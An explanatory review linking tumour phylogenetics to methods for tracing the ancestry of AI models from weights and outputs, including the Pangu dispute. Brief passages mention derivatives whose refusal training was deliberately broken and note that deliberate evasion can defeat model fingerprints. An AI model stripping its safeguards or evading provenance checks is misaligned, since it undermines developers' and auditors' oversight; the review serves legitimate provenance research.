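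Whether a mutation appears to be on the trunk or a branch depends on how many samples a researcher takes. A branch clone can take over a whole region, and its mutations then look like trunk mutations because every cancer cell there has them. Frankell and colleagues call this an illusion of clonality. According to the review *The Emerging Importance of Tumor Genomics in Operable Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, researchers with only one sample per tumour would have mistaken 76% of branch mutations for trunk mutations in the first 100 TRACERx patients. Sampling another region can move a mutation from the trunk to a branch, but it can't turn a true branch mutation into a trunk mutation.

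### Tracing metastases

When a patient who has had one tumour develops another, the second may be a metastasis or a new cancer. A metastasis shares mutations with the first tumour and belongs on the same tree, while a new cancer needs its own tree. Frankell and colleagues compared the DNA of 74 pairs of tumours with the doctors' diagnoses and found a mismatch in six. For instance, two of the 49 tumours diagnosed as recurrences did not share an origin with the first tumour, and two of the 12 diagnosed as new lung cancers did. Doctors might have treated some of these patients differently had they known.

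Three patients each had what seemed to be one tumour but was two or three unrelated tumours that had grown into each other. A program that assumes a single root could still draw a tree for such a mass, but the common ancestor at the tree's root would be a healthy cell.

Trees can also suggest where a metastasis came from. In Gerlinger and colleagues' first patient, region R4 of the primary tumour resembled the metastases more than any other region did. Its cells had about twice the normal amount of DNA, and one part of the chest-wall metastasis had nearly as much, so the metastasis may have grown from cells like those in R4. But the tree only establishes that R4 and the metastasis share a recent ancestor. That ancestor's descendants could have spread from elsewhere in the kidney, or cells could have travelled from a metastasis back to the kidney.

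### When mutations disappear or arise twice

All of this reasoning uses the infinite sites assumption. The commentary *Computing tumor trees from single cells* calls the assumption false in human tumours, because deletions often erase mutations and selection can favour the same mutation in separate clones. It remained unclear whether such violations happen often enough to show up in the data researchers collect.

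Kuipers, Jahn and colleagues (2017), in *Single-cell sequencing data reveal widespread recurrence and loss of mutational hits*, tested this on 12 published sets of single-cell data. They extended SCITE to allow one mutation in the tree a second event, either a loss or a second appearance on another branch. They calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there was a second event divided by the probability if there was none. A value above 1 favours a second event. In simulations with two or three cells per mutation, the test detected 50–60% of real violations and gave a false alarm in 5–10% of cases.

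Eleven of the 12 data sets had a Bayes factor above 1. The exception was a kidney cancer with only 17 sequenced cells. A lost mutation was the best explanation in seven data sets, and a parallel mutation was the best in four.

The evidence for parallel mutations is uneven. In one leukaemia, the same position in the gene C1orf105 seems to have mutated at the ends of two long branches, with a Bayes factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵. One ovarian cancer gave a similarly clear result, but in another the apparent parallel mutation could be a loss. In the fourth case, a 58-cell blood cancer that Jahn and colleagues had analysed with the original SCITE, the Bayes factor was only 30. Kuipers and colleagues concede that a single origin remains more probable there, because a repeat among 18 chosen mutations is so unlikely in advance.

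Losses are more plausible than repeat mutations, because a deletion of any length can erase a mutation, while a repeat mutation has to change one particular DNA letter. For a breast cancer that appeared to have lost a mutation in the gene PANK3, Kuipers and colleagues put the chance of a suitable deletion at about 1 in 500, and the chance of any of the 40 mutated sites changing twice at about 1 in 40,000. Allowing the loss moved the PANK3 mutation from a side branch of the tree to an early position near the root.

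The lost mutations in five leukaemias are more puzzling, because none was in a region where earlier work had found a large deletion. Smaller deletions could have removed them, or the mutated letter could have changed back. The data could also be faulty, as Kuipers and colleagues acknowledge that targeted sequencing can work badly at particular positions and produce similar errors in many cells. *Improving cellular phylogenies through the integrated use of mutation order* used a different method and found the same parallel mutation and the same loss in two of the ovarian cancers, but it used the same data, so any fault in them would have affected its results too.

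Bulk data provide separate evidence. Demeulemeester and colleagues searched 2,658 tumour genomes for positions where both of a cell's copies had mutated independently, and found 18,495 across 21% of the tumours. The number per tumour rises with the square of its total mutations, so heavily mutated cancers have by far the most. Two colorectal tumours had nearly 10,000 each.

Such double mutations can mislead researchers who use reads to put mutations in order. If some reads carry mutation 1 alone, others carry 1 and 2, and none carries 2 alone, mutation 2 may have arisen later, in a descendant of the cell that first had 1. But a single clone would produce the same reads if mutation 1 hit both copies of the chromosome and mutation 2 hit only one. In melanomas, typically about two thirds of the pairs with this pattern came from such double mutations and gave no information about the order of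 clones.

### Allowing losses: the Dollo model

The Dollo model keeps half of the infinite sites assumption. A mutation can arise only once in the tree, but any number of branches may lose it afterwards, and a branch that has lost it can't get it back. The name comes from Louis Dollo, a palaeontologist who argued that evolution does not restore complex structures once they are lost. (Safety training may produce a similar pattern in AI models, if an instruct model learns to refuse harmful requests and several of its derivatives separately stop refusing.)

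Suppose that some cells in a tumour have only mutation 1, some have only mutation 2, and some have both. No tree can explain this under the infinite sites assumption. Under the Dollo model, mutation 1 could have arisen first, then mutation 2 in a cell that already had mutation 1, and one line of cells with both could later have lost mutation 1. Or mutation 2 could have arisen first, followed by mutation 1 and then a loss of mutation 2. Both histories need two gains and one loss, so these cells alone can't show which mutation is older.

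If mutations could be lost without limit, any tree would fit any set of cells, because all the mutations could arise at the root and each cell could lose the ones it lacks. A useful method therefore has to limit the number of losses or penalise trees that need more of them. Jiang and colleagues note that the methods that relax the assumption have not yet been comprehensively tested on tumours.

*Inference of mutability landscapes of tumors from single cell sequencing data* re-examined four of the data sets that Kuipers and colleagues had used. Trees with a repeated or lost mutation fitted much better than the best tree without one, but many of these trees fitted almost as well as one another. Dropping the infinite sites assumption therefore makes the model more realistic but leaves more doubt about which tree is correct. In bulk data, a loss can also break the sum condition even without noise,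 because the children of a clone may together be more common than a mutation that some of them have lost.

### Mixed samples and mixed ancestry

Deletions and repeated mutations complicate a tree, but every cell still has one parent. Three quite different situations can make the data seem to show that a cell has two.

| Situation | What accurate sequencing of single cells would show | Do the genomes still form a tree? |
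|---|---|---|
| A sample contains several clones | Each cell fits on one branch | Yes |
| Several clones seeded a metastasis | Each cell fits on one branch, but the metastasis has cells from branches that separated before it formed | Yes |
| One genome has several sources | Different parts of the same cell's DNA fit in different places | No |

Sample R4 had some of the mutations typical of the metastases and some typical of the primary tumour, so if it were a single clone, it would need a parent on each branch. When Gerlinger and colleagues sequenced it more deeply, they found that the mutations it shared with the metastases were more frequent than those it shared with the primary tumour. They concluded that R4 contained two clones of different sizes and drew it as two points on the tree.

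Single-cell data can contain a small version of the same problem, because laboratories sometimes sequence two cells together by accident. The resulting "doublet" appears to have the mutations of both. Kuipers and colleagues cite rates as high as 40% on some equipment, so they had to allow for doublets in their test before counting a repeated mutation as real.

If a primary tumour has two sibling clones, B and C, and a single B cell founds a metastasis, all the cells there will have B's mutations and none will have C's. If cells from both clones found the metastasis, some will have B's mutations and others C's, but none will have both. A tree of clones can represent a metastasis with several founders, because B and C remain separate branches, each with cells in both tumours. A tree with one leaf for each tumour can't, because the metastasis would need two parents.

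The clearest case of a genome with several sources is the canine transmissible venereal tumour, which spreads when living cancer cells pass from one dog to another during mating. All these tumours descend from the cells of one dog that lived several thousand years ago, and the DNA in the nucleus of each cancer cell comes almost entirely from that dog. But mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA of about 17,000 letters, and the cancer has repeatedly picked up mitochondria from the dogs it infected.

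Strakova, Ní Leathlobhair and colleagues (2016), in *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, compared mitochondrial DNA from 449 tumours and 590 dogs. The tumours formed five groups scattered among the dogs. They would have formed one group if the cancer had always inherited its mitochondria, so it had captured new mitochondria from host dogs at least five times. None of the tumours still had the founder dog's mitochondrial DNA.

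Strakova, Nicholls and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent horizontal transfer identifies mitochondrial positive selection in a transmissible cancer*, studied 539 tumours by building one tree from nuclear DNA and another from mitochondrial DNA, then looking for places where the two disagreed. They found 19 transfers of mitochondrial DNA. Eleven involved the same type, far more than its frequency among dogs would predict. This type may copy itself more successfully than others once it is inside a cancer cell, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it simply moves between cells more easily.

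Both trees can be correct, because each describes the history of a different part of the cell. Sometimes the mitochondrial DNA alone requires two trees. The 2016 study found a group of tumours in which roughly the first third of the mitochondrial genome had a different history from most of the rest, because two mitochondrial genomes had exchanged pieces. Only a lineage network can show both sources in one diagram, as it can for a merged AI model.

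Nuclear DNA can move too, though there is much less evidence of it. In *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*, Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025) examined 47 of the dog tumours and found that seven, all from one branch, had an extra piece of DNA about 15 million letters long. It contained genetic variants that the other tumours lacked. It also had fewer mutations than the DNA around it, as expected if it had spent less time in the cancer. The researchers estimate that the cancer acquired it about 2,000 years ago. They found no such transfers in 119 tumours from two contagious cancers of Tasmanian devils.

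Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary human cancers. In the dogs, the captured DNA stood out because it came from a different animal. A patient's cancer cells and healthy cells have almost the same DNA, so a transfer between them would leave few recognisable differences.

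## Relatedness read from a model's weights

Two AI models are related if one descends from the other or if both descend from a common ancestor. Relatedness is symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of descent. Evidence that two models are related also doesn't show that one developer copied the other, because both may have started from the same third model.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, call this relation homology, the biological term for similarity that comes from shared ancestry. They treat two models as related if both were trained from the same random initial weights, and as unrelated otherwise, whatever text the models learned from. To check that trained weights preserve this difference, they trained four small models, using two sets of initial weights and two datasets. Their method linked only the models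 that shared initial weights.

### Why models need distances

Researchers judge whether two models are related by the size and pattern of the differences between their weights, combining millions of weights into one distance or similarity. They do this because fine-tuning leaves no discrete marks like a tumour's mutations, and independently trained models differ in practically every weight.

Researchers then have to decide how similar two models must be before shared ancestry is the best explanation. This threshold depends on the measure, because unrelated models score almost exactly zero on some measures and can score above 0.9 on others.

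### Distance, cosine and rank

The simplest measure of relatedness is the Euclidean distance between two models' weights. Horwitz and colleagues compute this distance for each layer and average it over all layers. In a tree of 21 models, three levels deep, the average had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. Parents and their children were closest together.

Geometry helps explain why this works. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that separate fine-tuning runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances add up. If every fine-tune moves a model by 1 unit, a parent and child are 1 unit apart and two siblings are about 1.41 apart. But some developers train much longer than others. A child that has moved 3 units is 3 units from its parent and about 3.16 from a sibling that has moved 1, so the parent is only slightly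 nearer. A correlation as high as 0.99 is therefore unlikely in a collection where the amount of training varies widely.

The second measure treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, or vector, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Independent vectors with billions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so unrelated models score near 0. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a copy whose weights were rounded to about four bits each, and 0.003 between Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape.

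Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, calculates relatedness without downloading whole models. It reads about half a million weights from each type of matrix. It chooses their positions based on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

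The cosine stays high after instruction training and after a fair amount of random noise is added to the weights. Zhang and Goldstein added noise to Llama-3.2-3B's embedding table, which holds a row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). With noise 30% as large as the weights, the cosine between the original and noisy tables was 0.958, and the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 54% to 51%. With noise as large as the weights, the cosine was still 0.707, but the model scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

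For models made with LoRA, Horwitz and colleagues judge relatedness by the rank of the difference between two models' weights. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that aren't zero. Rounding errors leave tiny values where there should be zeros, so the team counts only those above a threshold. They then take the highest rank found in any layer. A low rank is strong evidence that two models are related, but if someone later fine-tunes all the weights of one, or rounds them coarsely, the difference will usually have a high rank.

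### Curves across the layers

Distance, cosine and rank all require matrices of the same shape. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, avoid this requirement by reducing each matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its weights. They use the four attention matrices in each layer (query, key, value and output), which control how a model combines information from different parts of a text. This gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They correlate each curve with its counterpart from another model, stretching the shorter curve if the models have different numbers of layers.

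The curves hardly change during fine-tuning, and they can stay similar when the architecture changes. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel blocks and uses only some of them for each token. Its developers made it by "upcycling" an ordinary model, copying its weights into a larger architecture and training further. The new model's curves closely resembled those of the original.

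Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use singular values instead. They square a matrix's singular values, add them up and take the square root, calling the result spectral energy. They do this for seven matrices in each layer, the four attention matrices and three from the feed-forward part, and again correlate the curves. They tested three groups of models:

| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Energy similarity |
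|---|---|---|
| Different developers, trained independently | 27 | 0.31 on average |
| Same series but different sizes, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | 10 | 0.65 on average |
| A base model and a model fine-tuned from it | 20 | At least 0.997 |

The models in the middle group belong to the same series and share a design and a training process, but a larger model is usually not made from a smaller one's weights. A score of 0.65 may therefore reflect the developer's methods rather than a shared ancestor. The highest score in this group was 0.93, clearly below the fine-tuned models' scores.

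Since fine-tuned models all score close to 1, Chen and colleagues add a second measure to tell them apart. It compares the 256 directions in which each matrix stretches its inputs most, and concentrates on those that have rotated furthest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after 52,000. Meta's instruct version scored 0.814, and the instruct version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208 against its base. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to four bits gave a score of 0.357, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model had a lot of further training.

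### The Pangu dispute

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was about curves of this kind. Yoon and colleagues compared its curves with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected this accusation on 5 July 2025. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports Huawei's claim that it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and licensed and marked all the open-source components. The claim about open-source components answered another accusation. *Huawei Denies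 Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Pangu's published code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

Pangu and Qwen's score of 0.927 is suspicious only if unrelated models usually score much lower, and published results disagree on whether they do. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and report that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which would make Pangu and Qwen stand out. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to 27 unrelated pairs and got scores from 0.48 to 0.96. Five of those pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen, with Meta's Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B the highest at 0.956.

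High correlations between unrelated models are not very surprising. Each curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two curves with the same general slope will correlate strongly.

Someone should check Chen and colleagues' range independently before using it to clear Huawei. The weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, so its standard deviation and spectral energy measure almost the same thing on different scales. Yet Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.93 on standard deviation and 0.17 on spectral energy. The energy score also includes the three feed-forward matrices, but their correlations would have to average about −0.84 to explain the gap. It seems more likely that the two calculations differ in some other way.

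The measure works for ordinary fine-tunes. All 20 of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997 against their bases, well above any unrelated pair. Pangu's score of 0.927 is much lower, but upcycling followed by training on trillions of tokens might lower a true descendant's score too, so the score alone can't settle the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and list its origin as unclear.

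### A probability instead of a score

Zhang and Goldstein's own method avoids the need for a collection of unrelated pairs. It calculates how likely a match would be if two models had started from independent random weights. In most cases the embedding tables are enough:

1. Take the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, and find the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's.
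2. Find the reordering of the table's columns that comes closest to this rotation, and measure how well the two agree. The agreement, *c*, can be at most *n*, the number of columns.
3. Estimate an upper limit on the probability of such a good match between unrelated models:

*p* ≈ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

If the models are unrelated, the rotation is random, and its agreement with any particular reordering is usually within 2 of zero. The factor *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) corrects for the method picking the best of all possible reorderings. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 columns, so a match counts as evidence only if *c* exceeds about 102.

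Zhang and Goldstein tested this by giving that model a different vocabulary, resetting its embeddings to zero and training it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, which is too low to count as a match. After 3.3 billion, it was 179.6, and the probability of a chance match was about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings came to match the old ones because the rest of the model still used the old arrangement of columns.

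A probability this small rules out a chance resemblance between models trained from independent random starts, but it doesn't measure how closely the models are related. Given three related models, Zhang and Goldstein's method can't determine which two are closest, so it can't reconstruct their lineage tree.

### A test on models with known parents

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on real models whose developers had documented the parent. The tool combines four signals into a probability of descent: the curves of standard deviations, the cosine, the largest singular values, and the small vectors of scaling factors and biases in each layer. If a signal isn't available, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that missing data doesn't count as evidence. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and describes anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive.

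The test had 13 true pairs and 107 "hard negatives", which were pairs from different model families. For all 13 models, modelDNA ranked the true parent first among eight candidates. It gave every true pair a probability of at least 0.94 and every false pair at most 0.66, so there were no false positives. The test covered community fine-tunes, official instruct models and models that developers had trained further on large amounts of code.

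Bin Adil and Aamir say readers should take this as "no errors at this scale". Even if the 107 false pairs were independent, a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3% could pass this test by luck. ModelDNA's database has 37 base models, so an error rate that high would mean about one false match per model scanned. The actual rate may be far lower, but 107 pairs are too few to establish that. The false pairs also leave out wrong parents from the right family, such as a neighbouring version of Mistral, because those are related to the model in question.

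### A fingerprint from refusals

Xu and Sheng (*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, 2026) need access to a model's weights, but they compare activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. They record these activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They average this direction over the middle layers and compare models by the cosine between their averaged directions.

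One study tested 76 popular derivatives of six model families and matched every one to the right family. The derivatives included quantized models, LoRA derivatives, fine-tunes and merges. Typical fine-tunes scored 0.68 to 0.93 for similarity to their base model, and merges scored 0.67 to 0.79. Models trained independently by other developers scored below 0.1.

When Xu and Sheng tested two models whose safety training had been deliberately broken, the similarity dropped to about 0.5. They suggest treating such a drop as a sign of tampering, but two models are little evidence, and other changes can lower the score further. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with many of its weights pruned scored about 0.3 against other derivatives of the same model.

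This fingerprint is also a poor basis for a tree meant to show where refusal was lost. The loss itself will make a derivative appear more distant from its parent, and two siblings that lost refusal separately might appear closer to each other than they are. Distances between weights are safer because they don't single out any one behaviour.

### Where the comparisons fail

Any method that compares layers by position, layer 1 with layer 1 and so on, fails when the number of layers has changed. SOLAR-10.7B's developers built its 48 layers by stacking copies of layers from Mistral-7B, which has 32. ModelDNA reported the mismatch in layer counts but found no match. Zhang and Goldstein compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and recovered the exact construction, which was Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. ModelDNA doesn't yet search for this kind of evidence.

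Heavy quantization limits modelDNA in two ways. Some four-bit formats pack the weights in a way that the tool can't read. It returned no verdict on one such model, though it still ranked the true parent first. In formats it can read, rounding to four bits or fewer changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, so the tool can identify the parent but can't distinguish a fine-tune from a rounded copy. It also mislabelled a version of Nous-Hermes as a quantized copy, when the model was a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B so light that the cosine was 0.9998.

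Reordering a model's neurons also defeats some comparisons, because it moves the weights without changing the model's behaviour. This can happen innocently, as when software that converts Llama-type models to the GGUF format reorders some rows of the attention matrices. modelDNA has to undo this before comparing models. Many language models also allow a more general change, in which someone rotates all the internal coordinates and adjusts every layer to compensate.

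| Signal | After reordering neurons | After a general rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, cosine, rank of the difference | Fails | Fails |
| Standard deviation of each matrix | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Singular values | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zhang and Goldstein's embedding test | Works, and recovers the new order | Fails unless extended to other layers |

Bin Adil and Aamir list the standard-deviation curves among the signals that such changes defeat. That seems too pessimistic, since reordering a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation. They also suggest treating a low cosine similarity with matching singular values as a warning sign, because unrelated models would normally differ on both. Deliberate evasion can defeat even fingerprints that researchers believed were robust, so the absence of a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

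## Relatedness read from outputs, and the case of distillation

Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and only lets users send prompts and read the answers. To look for relatives of a closed model, researchers compare answers instead of weights. They give several models the same prompts and measure how similar the answers are. Matching answers are weaker evidence of common ancestry than matching weights, because unrelated models often give the same answer, especially when it is correct.

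### Prompts as genes

Geneticists describe a population by its allele frequencies, which are how common each variant of a gene is among its members. Populations that separated recently tend to have similar allele frequencies. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible next token as an allele. If a model continues a prompt with "cat" 80% of the time, "cat" is an allele with a frequency of 0.8 in that model.

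They compare two models with a formula from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei:

*S* = Σ*pq* / √(Σ*p*² × Σ*q*²)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token after the same prompt, and each sum runs over all tokens and all prompts. The similarity *S* lies between 0 and 1, and the distance is *D* = −ln *S*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible next tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then Σ*pq* is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, Σ*p*² is 0.68 and Σ*q*² is 0.52. The similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.942, and the distance is 0.060. The similarity is the cosine that Bin Adil and Aamir calculate for weights, applied here to token probabilities.

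The choice of prompts matters. If both models always continue a prompt with the same token, that prompt adds 1 to all three sums and pulls the similarity towards 1, whatever the models' history. Yax and colleagues give the example of "May the force be with", which every model will complete with "you". A prompt on which the models never agree is equally useless. The team therefore took lines from recent collections of mathematics and code and cut each one off at a random point between the 20th and 100th character.

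PhyloLM estimates the probabilities from outputs alone, by sampling the next token 32 times on each of 128 prompts, a total of 4,096 short queries per model. Taking fewer samples makes models look less alike than they are. With one sample per prompt, two identical copies of the first model above would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so their similarity would come out at about 0.68 instead of 1. When models divide text into tokens differently, PhyloLM compares the first four characters of their outputs.

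### Neighbour joining

To turn the distances into a tree, Yax and colleagues use neighbour joining, a method that Naruya Saitou and Nei published in 1987. It might seem enough to pair up the two closest models, then the next closest, and so on, but this goes wrong if some models have changed more than others. Suppose A and B are siblings, and so are C and D. A and C have changed little since they separated from their siblings, while B and D have changed a lot. The distances might be:

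| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 5 | – | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 6 | – | 5 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | – | 20 |

The closest pair is A and C, which are not siblings. Neighbour joining corrects for this by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. With *n* models, it calculates for every pair

*Q* = (*n* − 2) × distance between the two − total for one − total for the other

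and joins the pair with the lowest value. For A and B, *Q* is 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24, while for A and C it is 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22. C and D also score −24, and every other pair scores −22, so the method joins the true siblings.

It then replaces A and B with a new point that stands for their common ancestor. To find the distance from this point to C, it adds the distances from A and B to C, subtracts the distance between A and B, and halves the result, which gives (3 + 6 − 5) / 2 = 2. The method repeats these steps until it has connected everything in an unrooted tree.

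Neighbour joining adds every junction in the tree itself, so the models it started with all end up as leaves. This suits biologists who study living species, because the common ancestors are extinct, but it suits AI models less well. Mistral-7B, for example, is an ancestor of OpenChat-3.5 and Zephyr-7B-Alpha, but neighbour joining draws all three as leaves. If the measured distances exactly matched the distances along the tree, Mistral-7B's branch would have zero length and its leaf would lie on the junction. With real data, it usually has a branch of its own and looks like another sibling. Methods for building clonal trees of tumours avoid this problem because they allow a surviving clone to be the parent of another.

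### What PhyloLM recovered

Yax and colleagues first tested PhyloLM on models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed the parents. They gave it only the five models at the tips of the known tree, without their ancestors. It recovered the tree exactly with the mathematics prompts. With the code prompts, it found the right branches, but the software misplaced the root.

They then ran PhyloLM on 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They suspected that the chat interface added hidden text to each prompt for 31 of the closed models. These models would then not receive the same prompts as the others, so they analysed them separately. In both groups, PhyloLM mostly sorted the models into their known families, and within the Llama family it also separated different versions and sizes.

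The exceptions were Falcon, OPT, Pythia and the older GPT-3 models, which were partly mixed together. Different organisations trained OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models from scratch, but all used versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that some of the GPT-3 models were also trained on it. Shared training data can therefore make models resemble each other much as shared ancestry does.

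PhyloLM's distances can also predict a model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For model families left out of the calculation, the predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real ones. This makes the distances useful for estimating a new model's abilities with little computation, but it complicates using them to infer ancestry. If distance partly reflects ability, two strong models from different developers may look more closely related than they are.

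### Comparing whole answers

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare the meaning of whole answers rather than single tokens. (LLM DNA is unrelated to the tool modelDNA, which reads weights.) They give each model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six standard tests. A separate model converts every answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so "holiday" and "vacation" count as close. They join a model's 600 lists end to end and use random numbers to compress the result into a much shorter list, which they call the model's DNA. The compression roughly preserves the distances between models, and the length it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

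The team applied the method to 305 models from 153 organisations. They tested it on 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed were unrelated, training a classifier on 80% of the pairs and testing it on the rest. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a method gives a random related pair a higher score than a random unrelated pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. LLM DNA reached up to 0.992 and PhyloLM 0.788.

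The gap between the two methods is large, but the test was fairly easy because two models picked at random from 153 organisations usually have little in common. Each test set also contained only about 33 pairs. A harder test would be to separate a model's parent from an unrelated model with similar training data.

LLM DNA can fill gaps in documentation. The developers of Vicuna-7B-v1.1 and Orca-2-13B say they fine-tuned Llama but don't specify which version. LLM DNA placed Vicuna among the Llama base models and Orca among the Llama chat models. Wu and colleagues hope auditors will use such links to trace how security risks spread between models.

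Wu and colleagues also built a tree by neighbour joining, which runs roughly from older families such as Flan-T5 to newer ones such as Llama and Qwen. Nobody made Llama from Flan-T5's weights, so this part of the tree shows changes in how models behave, not descent. They suggest from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama, but their own fine-tuning experiment is a reason for caution. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. A thousand times as much data increased the distance by only about 16%, so branch length is a poor guide to how much training a model had.

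### Testing against control models

All these scores need a baseline, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure this baseline with control models, which are similar in purpose to the suspected parent but are known not to be ancestors of the model in question. Their test has three steps:

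1. Give all the models the same random prompts, avoiding prompts with an obvious next word.
2. Count how often the suspected child's first token matches the suspected parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
3. Check whether the match with the suspected parent is significantly higher than the match with every control.

Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 52% of prompts and the closest control on 47%. With 200 prompts, a gap this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time, so it would be weak evidence. With 1,000 prompts, it would appear by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Making several comparisons increases the risk of a false positive, so the test applies stricter limits to most of them. With ten controls, the smallest probability must be below 0.5%, and the limit rises step by step to 5% for the largest.

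Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with up to four billion weights. Of the parents it reported, 90–95% were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents.

The 5% limit covers only luck in the choice of prompts, not a badly chosen set of controls. Two medical models that different companies trained independently may agree with each other far more than either agrees with a general-purpose model, and more prompts would only make the false match look more certain. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The test may also miss a real relationship if one of the controls descends from the suspected parent, because that control will match the child well too.

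### A set of possible ancestors

Often a researcher has no particular parent in mind and has to check dozens of candidates. If 50 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 92%. Testing for a single best match isn't ideal either, because the candidates may include both a parent and a grandparent of the model.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of a model's possible ancestors. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the model's and find the closest candidate. To see how close the best candidate would be by chance, they shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, 1,000 times. If the real distance is smaller than in at least 95% of the shuffles, they move that candidate into the set and test the remaining ones in the same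 way, until none passes.

They prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%, or another level the user chooses. They tested this on 455 models. With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. These ancestors were successive generations in a single line, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find the parents of a merge.

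The guarantee holds only if the true ancestors' answers are still closer to the model's than unrelated candidates' answers are. If heavy fine-tuning has erased the resemblance, the method will miss the ancestor however many prompts it uses. Unrelated candidates also differ in how much they resemble a model. Qiu and colleagues found that larger candidate pools made the results somewhat worse when there was one true ancestor or none, which they attribute to candidates from the same family that resemble the true source. Even when the method returns a correct set of ancestors, it doesn't identify which one is the parent.

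### Shared mistakes

A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of common ancestry than a shared correct answer, because good models converge on correct answers. Scholars of old manuscripts reason similarly. If two copies of a text share a reading that two scribes would be unlikely to invent separately, the copies probably have a common source. These scholars call their diagram of descent a stemma, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) named the tool in *Stemma* after it.

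Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and looks for ones that the suspected ancestor gets wrong. It keeps a question if the ancestor mostly chooses the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and an unrelated model rarely does. It selects the best 40, favouring mistakes that the ancestor makes with confidence. It then asks the suspected descendant these questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. Such a mistake resembles a passenger mutation in a tumour, because it doesn't benefit the model but the model's descendants tend to inherit it.

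Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, it agreed with its instruct version 32 times and with the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On the 40 questions that Stemma selected, it agreed with the instruct version 39 times and with Qwen3-1.7B 10 times.

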